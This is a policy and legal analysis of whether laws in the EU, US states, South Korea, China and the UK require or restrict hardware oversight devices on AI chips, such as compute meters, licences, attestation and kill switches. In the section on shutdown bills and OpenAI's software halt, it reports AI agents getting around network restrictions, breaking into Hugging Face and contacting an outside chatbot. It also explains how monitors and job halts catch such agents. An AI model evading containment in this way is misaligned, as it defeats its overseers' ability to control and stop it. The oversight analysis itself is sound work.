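General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. A model above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold counts as having systemic risk unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the developer's extra duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

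The last duty comes closest to requiring hardware, but the Act leaves the method open. A developer could use chips that keep the model's weights inside a trusted execution environment, and present this as part of its security. It could also rely on guards, access controls and encryption. None of these measures requires a computation meter or an expiring licence.

Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to give the AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and the Code does not require a hardware oversight device either. *Article 55*, on euaiact.com, says that a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

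A meter would be most useful for the 10²⁵ threshold itself. Developers have to document the computing resources they used for training, and Commission guidelines from July 2025 let them estimate the total by multiplying four numbers:

training computation = number of chips × running time × peak speed × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, and it is usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer trains a model for 20 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, which is over the threshold, but only 6.9 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation, which is under it.

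A meter that counts clock cycles would confirm the running time and allow a calculation of the maximum number of operations, but it would not show the utilisation, which decides the case in this example. The developer's own device would have produced a signed record of up to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would have to explain why the real figure was lower. A meter that counts arithmetic operations would be much better evidence, provided it covered every chip in the training run and left out unrelated work.

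### What can the Commission demand from a developer?

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. The mildest, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, lets it ask for a developer's documentation and "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. If a developer already receives reports from a device, the Commission could ask for them whenever they are relevant to a duty, such as documenting training computation.

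A request for information does not clearly justify ordering a new meter. A developer can hand over records it has, and perhaps calculate a new figure, but installing hardware to generate future records is a different kind of task. Developers also face fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company that passes on a faulty meter's reading would be safer if it explained the meter's limits at the same time.

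The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, either when the information it requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), through source code, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more detailed. The access may extend to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and inspecting and modifying the system's state while it runs. It may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can set minimum speed and throughput requirements, and the provider must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

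This could let an evaluator read a device that the developer's own staff can read. It does not clearly let the evaluator require the developer to install one, because access to infrastructure normally means the infrastructure the provider already uses. An installed device could also interfere with an evaluation. If its licence ran out partway through and the chips dropped to 1% of their speed, the developer would probably have failed to provide the required access, and would be responsible for that failure even if the US government had blocked the renewal.

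Logging is a less obvious source of conflict. The Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. But a tamper-resistant device is designed to prevent the people using the chips from switching off its logging. If the device sends its records to a US chip designer, the designer might learn when the Commission tested the model and how much computing the test used.

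The regulation's drafters probably had the provider's ordinary software logs in mind. A device that records only weekly totals might reveal too little to count as tracking access. If the device records more detail, the simplest solution would be to run the evaluation on separate chips without one. This would protect the Commission's secrecy, but the evaluators might then want evidence that the separate chips were running the same model as the public service. A signed fingerprint of the model, made once before the test, could provide that evidence.

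The strongest power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to comply with certain duties, to implement mitigation measures after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power as one to "require" specific actions, the most extreme being withdrawal and similar restrictions.

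The article doesn't exclude a hardware device as a mitigation measure. Suppose an evaluation found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and that its weights were easy to steal. The Commission might ask the developer to keep the weights on chips with secure hardware. This would be easier to defend than an order to install a computation meter, because a meter doesn't prevent theft. The developer could still object that a cheaper measure would work equally well, or that it rents its chips and cannot alter them. No court has ruled on either argument.

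A developer could also offer to use the device. During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, a developer of a model with systemic risk can propose commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If a developer promised to run its next model only on metered chips and the Commission made that promise binding, the device would become compulsory for that developer only. This looks like the most realistic way for the Commission to require a device under the current Act.

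The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission has made an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act. It may, for instance, prevent a model from becoming available on the EU market. The order goes to the developer, who can usually obey it by blocking users in software.

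### How could a standard make the device useful without making it compulsory?

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity" under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which means the authorities start by assuming they have met the legal duties the standard covers.

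Here is how this could work for a computation meter.

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard on documenting training computation.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts one. It might allow either a tamper-resistant counter with certain properties or an independent audit of the developer's records.
3. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU officials attend the committee's meetings but take no part in drafting.
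4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

A developer with a suitable counter could then cite the standard, while one without it could choose the audit or persuade the Commission that another method was adequate. All three options would be legal, but the last would take more argument and its result would be less certain. If audits were expensive and cloud companies offered the counter as an ordinary feature, most developers might choose the counter even though no law required it.

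The presumption would apply only to what the standard covers. A perfect count of operations would support the developer's documentation of its training run, but wouldn't show whether the developer had tested the model properly. The authorities could also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the developer had trained part of the model on chips that the counter didn't cover.

If the standards process fails or takes too long, *Article 41* lets the European Commission, under certain conditions, write its own "common specifications", including for general-purpose models. These have a similar effect to standards, though a company that departs from them has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent. A standard or a common specification could describe the device in terms of performance, such as how much an attacker must spend to falsify the count. That would be better than naming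 a product, which would make European developers depend on whichever US company made it.

No published harmonised standard gives a computation meter this status. A committee might hesitate to write one because tamper-resistant counters still need research, according to Ansari's ratings. A standard for attestation on existing commercial chips would be easier to write soon.

### What do the US state laws require?

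California came closest to requiring hardware control in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that some customers were using. Operators could probably have done this in software, but this duty would have applied to the companies that possess the chips.

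Its successor, SB 53, imposes no such duty. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, as TensorFeed summarises. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

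SB 53 gives no state agency a general power to prescribe safeguards, so California could not use it to order a developer to install a device. But if a developer's framework stated that it trained models only on chips with attested shutdown software, ignoring that commitment could violate the law. Device records would be good evidence that the developer had kept the commitment. The developer could later change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and give reasons.

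New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places broadly similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A signed record of when a developer halted a job could help establish the sequence of events. It might not show when the 72 hours began, because that depends on what the developer's staff knew.

Device records could be more useful under Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Without these records, an auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety rules would have to rely heavily on logs that the company could have edited. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could also let outside auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights, which would ease developers' fears of theft. The law does not require auditors to use device records,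 and many will probably be content with documents and interviews.

Developers already comply with these laws largely through documents. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California's law and the EU AI Act. Unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds, so how a developer counts its operations has direct legal consequences, and OpenAI can do that counting itself.

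Politicians have become more interested in shutdowns since July 2026, when several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes three responses:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system.
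- The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill, would leave the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.
- Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September telling California officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

The first two are not law. The executive order directs state officials, so it does not require developers to install anything. It could still lead to a new bill or a technical specification, and officials who must test a switch regularly might prefer one with signed records.

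### South Korea, China and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closest to the EU model. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with computation above a threshold. A presidential decree sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds other criteria. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. None of these duties requires a hardware device. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them, but ordering a particular device would be hard to justify under that power unless nothing simpler could correct the violation.

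China regulates public chatbots mainly through its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply necessary technical and data support. An inspector could plausibly use it to demand existing device records. Article 14 requires providers to stop generating illegal content when they find it, which they can do with software. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the authorities arrange technical measures against it, such as blocking access from China, which doesn't require control over the foreign chips.

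The UK has no general AI safety statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and Ansari points out that this leaves the government with no obvious way to verify compliance if a developer stops cooperating. A developer could share device records voluntarily, but the institute can't compel it to. The institute might find the records more useful than a regulator would, because it can ask for whatever helps with a test and has no statutory evidence rules to satisfy.

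### What would hardware add to OpenAI's software halt?

In November 2026, following an incident on 20 September, OpenAI described a software system that does much of what legislators want from a kill switch. In the incident, an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first message got through, and that an employee confirmed seeing it three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but failed, so staff ended it manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

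OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new system, which tracks every job that uses a model in the company's research infrastructure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request.

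The process takes at most 35 seconds from the order to stop. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its public services, which OpenAI says already have their own means of taking models offline.

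Control Room is quite similar to an expiring licence. In both schemes, work continues only with a valid permission, and an old permission remains usable for a while. That period is 35 seconds with Control Room, but could be 30 days with a 30-day licence, which is about 74,000 times as long. Hardware could match the software only if each chip received a new licence every 35 seconds. For 10,000 chips, the issuer would have to sign about 286 licences a second. This is feasible, but the chips would need an almost unbroken connection, because a one-minute network failure could stop the whole data centre.

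Software is also more precise than a chip-level switch. Control Room can stop one job and leave the others running because it can identify which job each request for output comes from. A chip's licence circuit can detect only arithmetic, so it would stop everything on the chip along with the dangerous job. It also can't detect that an agent is contacting an outside chatbot. In the September incident, monitoring software found the problem within minutes, so a chip-level switch would have helped only with the last step.

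But Control Room depends on OpenAI's willingness to make it work. A foreign regulator cannot independently verify that the list of jobs is complete, that the 35-second figure holds in every data centre, or that nobody has exempted an important training run. Hardware could help. Chips that could run only jobs with a signed permission would make it much harder to keep a job off the list. Attestation could show that the halt software was running unmodified, and a protected log could record when each job stopped.

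For a foreign regulator, attestation would probably be the most useful of these because it doesn't give anyone a new power to stop the chips. The developer would keep control of the shutdown switch, and the regulator would receive evidence that the switch was in place. This arrangement would avoid most of the sovereignty problems of a shutdown command from abroad. Attestation would also be feasible sooner than an expiring licence, although Ansari's near-term rating for it doesn't extend to a hostile state that physically holds the chips.

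A switch that a regulator can operate itself becomes more attractive when the developer refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its systems, but it may still not be enough. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres around the world to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of those data centres. Stopping the chips in one country could shift the work to another. The regulator would need devices in every data centre with a copy of the model, or at least the cooperation of whoever ran the rest.

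### What this means for the French developer

The AI Act does not require the French developer to choose chips with a device. The developer serves the EU and Brazil, so the US state laws probably don't apply to it unless it starts doing business in those states. If the chips in Malaysia have a device anyway, the device's value to the developer depends first on what the chips are used for.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to training. If the developer trained its model in France and rents the Malaysian chips only to answer users' questions, the operations recorded by their meters don't count toward the threshold. Even if the service passed 10²⁵ operations after years of use, the model's classification wouldn't change. The Malaysian records would matter if the developer also trained or retrained the model there, but the developer would have to separate the training operations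 from the rest.

Since the Commission would ask the developer for those records, the developer should secure a contractual right to signed copies before it rents the chips. If the developer sells a high-risk system, Article 25 of the AI Act offers some help, because it requires suppliers of certain components and services to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. It is arguable whether an operator that rents out general-purpose chips is such a supplier.

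The same contract should cover a Commission evaluation. The developer may need chips whose logs don't go to the United States, and a promise that no licence will expire during the evaluation. The operator can make that promise only with the key holder's agreement, which the key holder can honour only if export law allows.

If the evaluation goes badly and the Commission orders the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, the developer can comply by blocking its EU users while the chips in Malaysia keep serving users in Brazil. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, since the company has its offices and probably much of its money in France. Letting the chips' licence lapse would also cut off the EU users, but it would cut off Brazilian users too, even though their government had issued no such order.

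## When does local law restrict or forbid the device?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone abroad could track its H20 chip or switch it off. The H20 was a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within US export limits. No US law required it to carry a tracking device, but a bill in Congress had made Chinese officials suspicious of the chip, which was already on sale.

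A government that objects to a device can keep the hardware out, or let it in and restrict what data leaves the country. China has rules for both. The EU mainly restricts what foreign governments can obtain. Malaysia, where the example deployment's chips are located, does little to restrict either hardware imports or data exports.

### The H20 summons

The regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). US legislators had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk.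 Nvidia had to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways into the chip) and submit supporting documents.

A summons does not penalize a company or establish that a backdoor exists. According to Geopolitechs, the maximum fine for a company under the law at that time was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. China opened one into Micron, a US maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and announced seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

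Laboratory tests can find a backdoor in a chip but cannot prove that it has none, so the most persuasive evidence would be the chip's design files and firmware source code. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign government as an export. Nvidia might therefore have needed a US licence to give the Chinese regulator the evidence it most wanted.

Nvidia replied by email the same day that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued more broadly that a built-in shutdown mechanism is a permanent flaw that the user cannot remove, and that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit it. The post cited the Clipper chip,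 in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that customers know about and control.

This argument is strong against remote shutdown, because a key that can stop thousands of chips is worth stealing. It is weaker against location reports, which cannot stop anything, and against attestation, which Nvidia already sells. Its strength against an expiring licence is in between, because the licence needs no remote access and can be disclosed in the contract, but the owner cannot turn it off. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose all such features, because it wanted to keep selling in China.

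Within weeks of the denial, Chinese authorities had nevertheless sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Advisor Perspectives (2025) gives possible location tracking and remote shutdown as one of Beijing's two concerns. In January 2026, The Decoder (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that China would probably allow the faster H200 for commercial use but bar it from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. Customs officers then reportedly blocked H200 imports. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* puts Chinese orders at more than two million chips, about three times Nvidia's stock.

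Fear of tracking cannot explain all of this. A rule that lets private companies use the chips but bars the chips from state computers looks like a security measure. But The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that by spring 2026 Beijing was telling its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors because Huawei's and Cambricon's now matched them. That looks more like industrial policy. The evidence doesn't show how many sales Nvidia lost for each reason.

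In July 2026, as the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What may a device in China report?

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in the country without official approval. The data need not be personal, secret or important. If a violation has serious consequences, a company faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan and can lose its business licence. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal information.

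Whether Article 36 applies therefore depends more on who receives the report than on what it contains. BIS has its own enforcement agents, so a Chinese operator that sent it location reports would probably need approval. A private chip designer in California is not a law enforcement body, and Article 36 does not mention such recipients. But if US law required the designer to forward the reports, Chinese officials could argue that the operator was supplying BIS through an intermediary. No published ruling applies the article to chip reports.

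Article 31 of the same law restricts exports of "important data", which can include information whose disclosure would endanger national security or the economy. Since March 2024, companies have had to seek an export assessment on this ground only if a regulator has notified them, or announced publicly, that their data is important. A list of every chip in a state computing centre might qualify, but one chip's response time is unlikely to. State secrets law could also apply at a military site.

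A device also uses cryptography, which China regulates separately. The Cryptography Law requires import licences for certain products that encrypt information and could affect national security or the public interest. The government's 2020 list covers encrypted telephones and fax machines, cipher machines and equipment for virtual private networks. An AI chip that only signs its reports is not obviously on the list, because a signature proves who sent a message without hiding its contents. A guarantee processor that encrypts all the traffic between chips would be closer to the listed products. Operators of critical infrastructure also have to assess the cryptography they use, and a purchase that might affect national security can lead to the kind of review that Micron failed.

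Using human inspectors instead of the device would not avoid all these rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) that Article 13 of Decree 834, a Chinese decree from spring 2026, restricts foreign entities' investigations of supply chains in China. The firm warns that even standard questionnaires and site visits may attract scrutiny. An auditor who counted chips in a Shanghai data centre for an American company could plausibly break this rule.

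### How can China stop companies from obeying foreign law?

China has several overlapping rules against foreign measures that it considers unjustified. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, China's 2021 blocking rules concern foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' normal business with companies in third countries. The commerce ministry can order people not to comply with such a law, and first did so on 2 May 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the order concerned US sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil.

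The November 2026 US rule on data centres fits this description quite well. It can prevent a data centre in Malaysia from serving a Chinese company, and so restricts business between China and a third country. If the ministry issued a blocking order, a Chinese customer might not be allowed to help the Malaysian data centre comply, perhaps even by filling in a form about its ultimate owner. This example applies the general rules, and China has issued no such order.

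The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, lets the Chinese government freeze assets and refuse visas in response to foreign sanctions. It forbids anyone to implement discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue. Morgan Lewis cites a case in the Nanjing Maritime Court that ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, or about $14 million. A designer with offices and customers in China is therefore at greater risk from such a lawsuit than one without them.

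China's Decree 835, which took effect in April 2026, is the law most relevant to an oversight device. Under Article 6, reproduced in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the justice ministry considers whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens, and it may consider other factors. If the ministry announces that the measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. A Chinese citizen or organisation with a special need to comply with the measure can apply for permission.

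The ministry used this power twice in the decree's first five months, both times against EU demands for information. The 15 May announcement concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners that the European Commission was investigating over suspected foreign subsidies. The 19 August announcement concerned a similar investigation of the online retailer JD.com. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the August announcement covered requests for extensive information about activities inside China, not the whole investigation. It did not specify which requests went too far.

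A US rule requiring reports from chips in Shanghai would raise the same objection. The designer could reply that a location report is narrow, whereas the justice ministry objected in the Nuctech case to demands for "broad and unnecessary" information, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash*. That reply might not persuade the ministry, because the decree gives it so much discretion.

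Chinese officials can put foreign companies that promote or help to implement an improper measure on a Malicious Entity List, then fine them, freeze their assets or forbid Chinese companies to send them data. They can also issue an order to a specific company and punish it for disobeying. CMS found no public use of either power by August 2026, and no published example of anyone obtaining permission to comply with a foreign measure.

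### Beijing's November warning

On 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department announced its data centre rule, China's commerce ministry said, "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures" (translation from Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

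China's commerce ministry specified no countermeasure and cited no Chinese law. It also asked for talks. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that the two presidents were to meet within days and that their trade truce was due to end in January. The statement was therefore partly a bargaining position. But China now has a procedure for turning such a complaint into a legal prohibition. US agencies took the risk seriously enough to warn American businesses about six Chinese decrees on 30 November, and the ministry rejected the warning the next day (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026).

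### What does EU law protect?

The EU's main relevant rules concern foreign governments' demands for data. The Data Act has applied since September 2025. Article 32 of the Act requires cloud companies and similar providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU in ways that would conflict with EU or member state law.

If a foreign court or agency orders such a provider to hand over data, an international agreement can make the order enforceable. Without an agreement, the provider may comply only if:

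- the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects or infringements;
- a court in the foreign country can review the provider's objection;
- that court can take account of interests protected by EU law.

Even then, the provider must disclose as little as it can, and must normally tell its customer first.

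An order to send BIS a weekly report from every chip in Frankfurt would probably not be specific enough. US law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review, which could be another problem. These are inferences from the text of Article 32, which no EU court has applied to an oversight device.

The article also has a large gap, because it binds the data centre operator, which sells computing services, but not a chip designer in California that receives reports under a contract. Once the designer has its own copy, US officials can demand it from the designer. The operator might have breached its duty to take preventive measures by agreeing to send the reports, but a contract to send technical data to a supplier is very different from an order to disclose data to a government.

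Personal data gets more protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 48, a foreign judgment or official order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it relies on an international agreement. Without one, the company may still be able to send the data if it has a lawful reason to disclose it and uses one of the GDPR's permitted routes for sending it abroad. For routine reports to an American designer, the permitted routes include standard contract clauses and, if the designer is certified, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Neither route gives the company a lawful reason to satisfy every later demand from a US agency. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

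The EU also has a 1996 Blocking Statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them recover damages for losses those laws cause. But it covers only the laws listed in its annex, which are US measures on Cuba and Iran. The annex does not include the US export regulations or the Chip Security Act. The Commission can add laws to the annex unless Parliament or the Council objects, and it did so in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The annex already lists parts of two earlier US defence acts, so the Commission could in principle add a chip provision from this year's defence bill.

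Companies still face a dilemma after a law is listed. After the United States restored those sanctions, Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may cancel without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying the US sanctions, it must prove otherwise. National courts must also consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. The operator of a European data centre that needs American chips could also argue that it would suffer such losses.

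### When does a location report become sensitive?

Suppose the device reports that chip 8841 answered a server at 14:02:07 on 9 December, after 6.3 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, the chip was within 630 km of the server. The report itself shows nothing more, but the internet address it comes from may identify the site more precisely.

| What the recipient has | What it can learn | Likely status |
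| --- | --- | --- |
| One report from a company's data centre | A chip was switched on somewhere in a large area | Ordinary technical data |
| One report from a researcher's own computer | When and roughly where the researcher was working | Personal data, if the recipient can identify the researcher |
| A year of reports from 10,000 chips | The size of the site, its growth and its failures | Confidential business information, perhaps a trade secret |
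| The same reports from a defence ministry's chips | The size and condition of a military facility | Possibly a state secret |

In a 2023 case between the truck maker Scania and German car parts dealers, the Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal for someone who can reasonably link it to an individual. The same should apply to a chip number. The designer knows which company bought chip 8841, but a company is not an individual, so data centre reports will seldom be personal data. That changes if the device also logs which user's job was running.

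In large numbers, the device's reports can reveal confidential information about the operator's business. If 10,000 chips each report once a day, the designer collects 3.65 million reports a year, enough to see when the operator expanded and how often its equipment failed. EU law protects such information as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret and the operator takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An operator should therefore insist on a confidentiality clause before it sends any reports.

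Whether the state protects the device's figures can depend on who rents the chips. If a defence ministry rents a rack that a games company used last month, the device will keep producing the same three figures, but sending them abroad could now be a crime. The device may not detect the change of tenant, and its designer may not know about it, so the operator needs a way to stop the reports.

### The same rack in Malaysia, Frankfurt and Shanghai

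Suppose the operator could install the rack from the example deployment in any of three places, and the US government has licensed export to each. The US designer holds the keys and receives the reports.

| Event | Malaysia | Frankfurt | Shanghai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The device sends routine reports to the designer | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if they contain no personal data | Uncertain; unlawful without approval if the reports contain state secrets |
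| BIS orders the operator to hand over reports stored on site | No general ban on disclosing non-personal data | Allowed only under an agreement or the Data Act's conditions | Needs Chinese approval |
| A private auditor counts the chips for the designer | Lawful if the operator agrees | Lawful if the operator agrees | May break Decree 834 |
| The government objects to the device itself | It would need to find a suitable power | It can ban critical components in some infrastructure | It can order a cybersecurity review |

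Malaysia is the easiest location for the device. Its data protection act covers personal data in commercial dealings, and Malaysia has no close equivalent of China's Article 36. Location information could also help the government enforce its own export rules. In July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country, and a device could show when chips had left.

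Germany can also exclude hardware, so the data rules alone don't settle whether the device is allowed in Frankfurt. The interior ministry can forbid critical components in certain infrastructure if they threaten public security. In 2024, after a review under this power, mobile operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. Using the power against American chips would be drastic, and an ordinary commercial data centre might not be covered. But the power is meant for risks such as a component that a foreign government could switch off.

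The operator in Shanghai might comply with every rule on data and still lose the chips. The H20 summons concerned what a foreign party might be able to do to the hardware, so encrypting the reports or keeping them in China would not have resolved that concern. Chinese officials would be more likely to accept a device with no shutdown function, if they believed the function was absent.

### Can the device reveal less?

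One solution is a verification server in the host state, run by a body that both governments accept. The server would time the signals, keep the raw reports and send only its conclusion abroad. It would also estimate the chips' location more accurately because it would be close to them.

The foreign government then has to trust the server. If somebody has secretly moved the server to another country or altered its clock, its measurements are useless. Attestation can show that the server runs the agreed software, but people still have to inspect the building. An operator without an American parent company would also be safer. If an American cloud company's German subsidiary runs the server in Frankfurt, a US court might order the parent to produce the raw reports.

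The server could also give only a yes-or-no answer on whether the chips are where they should be, instead of sending 10,000 locations. The parties should fix the questions in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal almost anything. For example, someone could find the exact number of chips present within 14 questions by asking whether there are at least 5,000, then halving the remaining range with each question.

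They also have to allow for failures that aren't due to cheating. If 1% of chips miss any given check, as in the earlier illustration, a site with 10,000 chips will have about 100 failures a day, and the answer to "Did every chip respond?" will practically always be no. Suppose the parties tolerate up to 200 failures a day. An operator could then sell 80 chips to a smuggler and still pass, with about 179 failures.

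A better question is whether every chip has responded in time at least once in the past 30 days. Chips that haven't been smuggled would rarely miss all 30 daily checks, except in a long network failure, while a chip that was gone for good would eventually make the answer no. But a smuggler could get up to a month's head start. Once the answer is no, investigators need to know which chip is missing. The server could first give the chip's number to the host state, which would then decide what to tell the foreign government.

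These designs protect business secrets well and keep most of the data within reach of local law. They fit the EU's rules especially well, since the Data Act requires providers to disclose as little as possible. They help less in China, because Article 36 sets no minimum amount of data, so even a single "yes" sent to BIS could need approval.

### Would consent or a legal excuse work?

The host state's consent solves the problem more directly. The Data Act and the GDPR both allow for international agreements, and Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 4 of Decree 835 also provides for treaties and consultations when China and another state claim jurisdiction over the same conduct. Malaysia could plausibly consent to limited location checks, because it already controls exports of the same chips. China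 is unlikely to consent while it describes the US rules as coercion.

Without consent, a company can plead foreign legal compulsion, arguing that another country's law forbids compliance with the order. Nuctech tried this in the EU when the Commission demanded access to employees' mailboxes stored in China. It argued that disclosure would break three Chinese laws, including the Data Security Law (JD Supra, *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*). In August 2024 the General Court refused to suspend the demand. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Chinese laws prohibited disclosure only without prior authorisation, which Nuctech had not claimed to have requested.

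That was an interim decision. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* reports that the court heard the main case in April 2026, a month before China's justice ministry declared the EU's demands improper. A company that followed the court's hint today would have to ask that same ministry for permission, though a refusal would at least be good evidence that the conflict was real. The case is also awkward for the EU, which wants foreign companies to produce data despite Chinese blocking laws while its own Data Act requires European companies to resist similar foreign demands.

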